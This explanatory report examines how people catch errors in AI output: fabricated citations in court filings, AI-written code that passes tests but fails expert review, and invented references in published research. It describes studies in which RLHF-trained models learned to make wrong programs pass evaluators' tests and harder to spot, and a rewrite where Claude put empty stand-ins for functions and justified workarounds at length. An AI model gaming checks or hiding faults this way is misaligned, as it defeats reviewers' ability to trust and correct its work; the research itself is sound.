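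Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to respond, then told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. They listed seven doubtful decisions, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In late April the two lawyers submitted what ChatGPT had supplied as the text of the decisions, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

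Castel sanctioned both lawyers and their firm on 22 June, almost four months after the brief. They had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to the six judges ChatGPT had named as authors of its invented opinions. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. This still seems to be true. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that candour, delay and concealment often determine how severe the consequences become.

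Castel's sanctions order also spread the error for a few days, because he had attached the fake *Varghese* opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, added the opinion's full text, with links to the fake cases it cited. Both soon removed the text, according to the UNC Law Library.

The lawyers in *Mata* were warned quickly, but they made things worse. A Louisiana lawyer did much the same in 2026. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, written by the AI chatbot Claude. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

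Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing were not real, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### Real cases that do not say what the brief claims

The cases in Brinsa's example were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with the AI tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, such a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a decision as accepting it under certain conditions. The decision would exist, but someone would have to read it to discover that it doesn't say this.

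Checking such a claim means separating what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing, which takes longer than searching for the case by title. The answer may still be arguable, because lawyers have long stretched decisions to fit their case. A misdescribed decision can therefore pass for ordinary advocacy or an honest misreading, while an invented one is almost proof of careless AI use. Judges are less likely to notice misdescribed cases, and less likely to blame AI when they do, so the database probably undercounts them.

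Citations of real authorities that do not support the claim are common even in the recorded cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports them in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database, or 42%. One filing can contain several kinds of error, and the share is lower when errors are counted individually. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors that classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations.

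One entry in the database suggests that courts overlook invented material. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking program, which found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

Programs like this could reduce the work of checking, but they also raise many false alarms. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson assembled 1,300 legal passages, most of them from real briefs in which they had planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5, equipped with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall, including 83.2% of the misrepresentations but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its reported F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are justified, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41%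 of its objections were justified. A lawyer would have to investigate all of them. False alarms would probably make up an even larger share of the objections in ordinary briefs, where errors are probably much less frequent than in the test.

### How often the tools are wrong

Specialist legal research tools search a database of real law before they answer, which should prevent most fabrications. Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in *Hallucination Free?* (2025), including products from Westlaw and Lexis, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free. In an earlier study that Demir cites, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

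Specialist tools appear less often than ChatGPT in court decisions. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, six a Westlaw product and three a Lexis product. This could mean the specialist tools are safer, fewer of the lawyers in trouble used them, or their errors are harder to spot.

In a newer study, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight general-purpose models, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference. The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are shares of citations, while the 17% to 33% is a share of queries, so they aren't comparable. They also leave out real cases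 that the models misdescribed.

If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being hallucinated, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, compared with 22% at the 2024 rate. In practice the errors probably cluster, so fewer briefs would contain any. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

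Demir's own experiment, from October 2026, may explain why models attach real cases to the wrong claims. He showed models passages in which a court cited a decision and asked which of several summaries described what that decision had held. For 1,670 passages, he removed the correct summary, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose models chose a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those passages, depending on the model. These were mostly inexpensive models running at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. The most cautious model tested, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, chose a wrong summary in 30% of the same passages. It also rejected the correct summary in 26% of the passages that had one.

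### Who finds the errors

Lawsuits have a safeguard that a doctor's inbox lacks, because the other side employs someone who gains if the filing is wrong. *Mata* suggests that such a person will find errors the author missed, but other cases are less encouraging. Published accounts of the following ten cases indicate who raised the problem.

| Case | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
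| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | Opponent | $5,000 penalty |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York | Opponent | Judgment against the client after repeated false citations |
| *Massetti v. Greenspring*, Florida | Opponent | Magistrate recommended no sanction for a self-represented plaintiff |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | Court | Sanctions, but no fees for the opponent |
| *In re Richburg*, South Carolina | Court | Compulsory training |
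| *In re Jackson Hospital*, Alabama | Court | Firm paid over $55,000 of opponents' fees |
| *Suday v. Suday*, Texas | Court | Warning |
| Injury case before Judge Edwards, Louisiana | Court | $1,000 fine and a course |
| Appeal before Judge LaSalle, New York | Court | Order to argue whether sanctions were due |
| Case with invented citations on both sides, Mississippi | Court | All four lawyers removed |

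The court raised the problem in seven of the ten cases and the opponent in three. The accounts seldom distinguish judges from their staff, so it is unclear how often clerks found the problem. These cases also don't show how often courts catch such errors in general. Legal writers discussed *Noland*, the New York appeal and the Mississippi case partly because the opponents had missed the errors or made their own. Without those three, the court raised the problem in four cases and the opponent in three.

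Still, these cases show that a motive to look for errors is often not enough to catch them. In the New York appeal, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten others that misrepresented the law. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that Judge Hector LaSalle asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised them. In Mississippi, one side's filing and the reply to it both contained invented citations. A local lawyer had signed off on each, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*.

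One reason is that clients must pay for the checking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support uncontroversial or tangential points, so an opponent has little reason to look them up. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer must still study each apparent error, rule out a typing mistake and write up the result.

If checking a filing takes two and a half hours at $400 an hour, and one filing in 50 contains an invented case, an opponent who checked every filing would spend $50,000 for each bad one found. Courts sometimes make the offender pay. A judge in Puerto Rico awarded $24,492 to firms whose opponents had filed at least 55 defective citations, the ABA Journal reports, and Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes an award to the lawyers who uncovered false citations in a New York case. These awards cover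 work on the bad filings, but not the hours spent checking the other 49. Opponents would do better to check selectively, starting with citations that could decide the case or filings that already look suspicious.

Judges have begun to fault lawyers for failing to catch an opponent's fake citations. The California court in *Noland* refused to award fees to an opponent who had not spotted them, and ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that other courts have admonished lawyers for the same failure. According to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026), these decisions do not yet amount to a formal duty to check an adversary's citations.

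The database can't show whether opponents find more errors than authors do, because it omits the invented cases that lawyers catch before filing. An author who caught 95% of the inventions would appear in it only for the other 5%. The decisions do support the narrower claim that a second reader with something to gain catches some errors that the author let through. To compare the two readers' detection rates, someone would have to plant errors in drafts and count how many each reader found.

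### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges are the last to check a filing before it affects anyone's rights, and they can introduce AI errors themselves. In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings full of errors after failing to verify AI output, according to Straight Arrow News. They later told the US Senate that a law clerk in one office and an intern in the other had used AI tools. Both judges withdrew their rulings after lawyers for the losing side, who had every reason to read closely, pointed out mistakes.

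A losing party may also check the citations too late. In a California case that EDRM describes, a trial judge signed an order that cited fake authorities. Torres, who later appealed, had drafted the order himself and submitted it to the judge. The appeal court agreed that relying on fake authorities was an error, but held that he had forfeited the complaint by not raising it in time.

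## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

A programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it, whereas a lawyer who doubts what a citation supports has to read the decision, and a physician who doubts a diagnosis may have to wait and see how the patient does. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can execute, reject many mistakes. Programmers also write automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A large project may have thousands of tests, and a computer can repeat them after every change.

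Tests cover only the cases that someone chose. This short Python function divides a restaurant bill, in cents, among several people:

```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share = cents // people    # divide and drop any remainder
    return [share] * people
```

The function passes a test that splits 900 cents among three people and another that splits 1,000 cents among four. But if three people split 1,000 cents, each pays 333 and one cent remains unpaid. Neither test reveals the error, because neither leaves a remainder. A programmer who forgot about remainders when writing the function may well forget them again when writing the tests, and so may an AI system that writes both.

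Tests also catch few security flaws if they cover only what an honest customer would do. A web shop might pass every test in which customers open their own invoices, yet show another customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the page's address. Nor does passing tests show that code is easy to maintain. If the same tax rule appears in five places, every test may pass, but a programmer who later updates the rule has to find all five.

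Someone has to read the code to find such faults, and seeing the tests pass can make them less careful. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed silent defects when the checks passed.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows that an expert's review can add a good deal to what the tests reveal. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone else usually reviews before merging.

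The pull requests addressed real problems in three projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades AI-written fixes with automated tests. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed those tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, to see how strict the maintainers were.

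The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes and roughly a third to a half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR estimates that about half of the AI fixes that passed would not be merged.

Some rejections were about style or the project's standards. In others, the maintainers said the fix broke other code or did not solve the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many rejections came from such functional errors. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found that recent Anthropic models had improved mostly in code quality.

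A rejection does not prove that the code had a fault. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that the projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may be false alarms, and others may reflect standards that have since changed. METR therefore tried a looser measure, counting any fix that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the AI fixes still scored roughly half as well as the automated tests suggested, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

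The AI systems had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated tools. METR had no independent list of the faults in each fix, so it could not calculate what share of them the maintainers caught. If all four maintainers would have overlooked a security hole, the fix containing it counts as a success.

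The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of the problems. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests in other coding benchmarks can be "overly strict".

### Training a model on what people accept

Human judgments of AI output can also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's outputs, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use the ratings as a substitute for checking correctness directly, which often takes too much work. When people approve wrong answers, the training can reward those answers.

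In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two small language models, each for a different task, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained this model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences.

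In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic puzzle. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers then compared the students' verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per puzzle.

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but their correctness barely improved. Approval of the answers rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points with the general one. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). To see whether errors had become harder to catch, Wen and colleagues looked at the questions and puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training.

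| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers' detection rate thus fell from about 70% to 52%. They put in at least as much effort with the trained model, spending an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 for the untrained model, and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes with the trained model. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results cannot show whether senior programmers would have been misled less often.

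An invented example shows how approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Fifty are correct, 40 have faults that a checker can usually see, and 10 have faults that are hard to see. The checker accepts 95% of the correct programs, 10% of those with visible faults and 90% of those with hidden faults. Now suppose training turns 20 of the visible faults into hidden ones and fixes none.

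| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 50 |
| Programs with visible faults | 40 | 20 |
| Programs with hidden faults | 10 | 30 |
| Programs accepted | 60.5 | 76.5 |
| Share of faulty programs accepted | 26% | 58% |

Fixing a visible fault raises a program's chance of acceptance from 10% to 95%, and hiding it raises the chance to 90%. The reward is almost the same, so training will favour whichever change is easier for the model to learn. A model can learn to hide faults without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned approval. A checker who could see every fault would remove the reward for hiding them. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of approval, the wrong outputs misled people much less often.

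Wen and colleagues lacked a large collection of human judgments of programs, so they designed the programming reward to imitate such judgments. Because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle.

After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. Before the training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. The new programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

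### Doubts about the 2024 experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the question-answering task, the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could usually do no better than guess. The reward model was given no passage, so it could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true.

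Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards went along with more correct answers. But the short passages cannot fully explain the original result, because when they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little but did not again earn higher rewards while becoming less accurate.

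Their criticism of the programming task is weaker. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply printed there, the original researchers say that many companies shorten texts during training, and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read it.

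Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the increase in accepted errors still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it is doubtful that normal training would produce as large an effect, especially on questions. Neither side disputes that training on approval can reward misleading output, and the critics say this has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimised for users' ratings.

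### More code than reviewers can read

Someone examined every program in these experiments, which is harder to arrange at companies that write most of their code with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

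By April 2026 the average active developer at the company was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

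The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| Human review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
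| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found no problem. Still, when reviewers have twice as many changes to review but comment on about the same number, they are probably reading many of the others less closely.

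Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, attracted about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Human attention declined for both kinds of code as volume increased.

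*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories, or shared stores of code, from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI received a formal human review, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

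*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and that changes from people with little previous involvement in the code passed with less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged AI agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average. Fast merging therefore does not always mean careless review. The agents may also have received simpler tasks.

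### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. It might have risen if weaker review had let more faults through. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%.

Sound review would keep the revert rate flat, but so could faults that nobody has found yet. The rate is a product:

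revert rate = share of merged changes with a fault × share of those faults found × share of found faults that lead to a revert

The revert rate can stay the same when review gets worse. If 2% of merged changes contain a fault, and programmers find and revert half of those changes, the revert rate is 1%. It is still 1% if worse review lets faults into 4% of changes but programmers find and revert only a quarter of them. Programmers may also patch a fault without reverting the original change, in which case the revert rate doesn't count that fault.

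One reason to expect undiscovered faults is that much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended in April 2026. The share of AI-written code rose most steeply after Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A crash on the home page would have shown up within months, but a security hole or an awkward design might not cause trouble for years.

Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower. The company's volume grew about 9% a month on average. If programmers typically revert a faulty change two months after merging it, this month's reverts belong to a smaller, earlier batch of changes. Dividing them by this month's total would understate the true rate by about 15%.

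The figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

The researchers found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out faults that a colleague fixed or that took longer than two weeks to appear.

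The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It is weak evidence that reviewers are catching subtle errors. A better test would be to pay experienced programmers to look for faults in a random sample of merged changes, without time pressure.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, is a more extreme case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner had an interest in the project's success because he created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

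The original contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. That averages 48,700 lines of the original a day, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first full draft at about two days. Sumner's hourly figures for 4 May add up to almost 800,000 new lines. He spent most of the remaining time getting the code to compile and pass its tests.

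Sumner would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to finish the original in 11 eight-hour days. As a rough guide to a realistic pace, Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent about nine minutes on a program of at most 384 tokens, or perhaps 40 lines, which is about 260 lines an hour. At that speed, a single day's share of Bun would take 187 hours, and the whole program about one working year. Checking a translation may be easier than judging the solution to a puzzle, because the original shows what the code should do, but the reader also has two versions to read. Even at their slower pace, the evaluators accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

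Sumner did not try to read everything. After one copy of Claude translated a file, at least two others reviewed it as AI critics, models used to find faults in another model's output. They saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One critic found code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

The compiler was another check. It initially reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude fixed. Bun's existing test suite was a further check, with more than 60,000 tests on one version of Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. According to Bun's figures, nobody skipped or deleted any tests to make the new version pass.

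Sumner read the instructions for the translation, compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he found a problem, he usually changed the process that had produced it rather than fixing the line by hand. At one point Claude was putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

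A reviewer who reads only samples of the code can find faults like this because they recur throughout it, but will probably miss a mistake that occurs only once. Reading a random 5% of the lines would give the reviewer only a 5% chance of catching a given one-line mistake, even if they recognised every mistake they read.

The Rust version passed every test before Sumner merged it, but it contained at least 19 new faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the program added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a statement that checks an assumption. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose runs it only in the programmers' debug version. The feature therefore worked in the debug version but sometimes broke in the one released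 to users.

Comparing the code in the two languages side by side is a poor way to catch such a fault, because the lines match. The reader has to know that Rust will discard the instruction.

Another fault arose because Claude had used 64 as a temporary value for the size of a storage block, where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but none of the tests had.

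The nineteen known faults amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, which is remarkably few. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. But Sumner published the count less than two months after merging the code, so it includes only faults found by then. In that time, the team had run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, with 100 billion automatically generated inputs. The parser tests led to about 15 further fixes.

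The code was also in wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been running on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed tool.

This success depended on Bun already existing. The old program and its tests provided correct results to compare the new one against, so the machines could check far more code than Sumner could read. A programmer who asks an AI system for a new feature often has no earlier version to compare it with, and may have to write the tests or review tests the AI wrote. New features made up a growing share of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company.

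## Errors in published research and reports that reviewers missed

An error in a published paper can go unnoticed for years because it causes no visible failure, whereas faulty code often crashes or misbehaves after release. Before publication, a paper is read by its authors, editors and a few peer reviewers (specialists the journal asks to judge the manuscript). Any error they miss remains until a reader notices it.

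### Three errors that outsiders caught

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a group of medical AI models, with a blog post and a research paper. The paper gave examples of scan abnormalities that radiologists had missed and the AI had caught. One was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning damage from a past stroke, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Physicians typically treat a stroke in one very differently from a stroke in the other.

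Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also does research with AI, caught the mistake soon after publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it. Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked how the error was missed.

Any physician who reviewed the paper must have known the term "basal ganglia", as Moore did, so he probably noticed the error because he came to the text fresh. Google later said that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data. People who read many scan reports may therefore have seen it before and corrected it in their heads without noticing.

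When Moore alerted Google, the company changed the word in the blog post without saying so. He objected publicly, and Google restored the original wording with a caption explaining it. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its account more than a year later. Google maintains that the error did not affect the meaning of the scan report. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thinks the model more likely invented the term than misspelt a real one.

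In the second case, the knowledge of the person who found the errors mattered more. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 made-up references, DigiconAsia reports. The 237-page document also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

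News reports do not say how many people had read the review, but it got past at least the consultants who wrote it and the officials who published it. Rudge knew the supposed authors, and more than a dozen of the fabricated references named his colleagues. He told Accounting Times that he "was in no doubt". A reader who didn't know the field had little reason to check the references.

In early October Deloitte supplied a new version and agreed to a partial refund. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) describes more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. According to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*, the new version also disclosed the use of GPT-4o, which the first had not mentioned. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reports that Rudge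 also found advice that was inconsistent with the research it cited, a subtler problem that replacing the invented references does not fix.

The third error concerned whether some mathematics was new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

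Bloom called the claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved them. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he personally does not know of a solution. The mistake was to read "open" as "unsolved", so checking every proof line by line would not have revealed it. Bloom saw it at once because he had written the label himself.

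Weil deleted his post, but the episode also showed the limits of Bloom's expertise. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes his careful work on the list, which included deciding what Erdős had meant by his more ambiguous problems. Bloom had still missed published solutions to ten problems on the list, and GPT-5 found them.

### An audit of 97 million references

These errors became news because someone corrected them. Counting the errors that nobody noticed requires searching a large body of work without waiting for complaints. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported such a search for invented references in a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026.

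Researchers audited 2,471,758 biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the papers' references had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one paper's record. The researchers' software looked up each number and compared the record with the title and other details in the reference.

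A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an author shortening a title or copying the wrong number for a real paper. The researchers used a series of filters, with AI assistance, to remove harmless differences in wording. They then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed and three other databases, including Google Scholar. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they counted a title found in any database as a reference error and a title found in none as a fabrication.

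| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

In total they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, all missed by the papers' authors, reviewers and editors. Publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers, or about 45. But Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that none of the retractions were due to the invented references and that the corrections did not address them.

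More corrections may follow, because some of those papers had been out for only weeks or months and journals often take a long time to investigate. Still, the researchers found no corrections for thousands of invented references in the literature, while Deloitte's twenty or so became international news.

Editors also disagree about whether to retract or correct a paper with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, want journals to retract any paper that has one, because its authors are responsible for the whole text. Topaz prefers a correction when there are only one or two and they are incidental to the findings. He told Retraction Watch that many invented references are probably honest mistakes (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). About 91% of the affected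 papers had only one or two.

### How far to trust the count

The audit includes some false alarms. When the researchers validated their system on 500 records, 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. If this rate holds for the whole set, roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

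The number of fabrications the researchers missed may matter more, but they did not measure it. They left out about 28 million references that had no PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the share of fabricated references may be higher in that group than among the references they checked.

A second audit suggests that the omission is large. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers made public before peer review). Some real works are missing from databases, so they measured how often titles could not be matched before chatbots became common, and attributed the later rise above that level to AI. They did not try to determine whether each reference was invented.

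By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of all references in a PubMed Central sample were invented. The sampled papers had about 51 references each, so this is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. In their audit, Topaz and colleagues counted 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about one twenty-seventh as many. Part of the gap could come from authors citing more real works that the databases lack. But the lower count is consistent with the audit's omissions, and is best read as a minimum.

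Neither group shows that AI wrote any particular reference. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, also invent references. The timing of the rise and the link between signs of AI writing and missing references both suggest that AI is a major cause. If other causes had stayed at their 2023 level, they would account for only about 7% of the invented references in early 2026. But paper mills may have grown too, partly by using AI.

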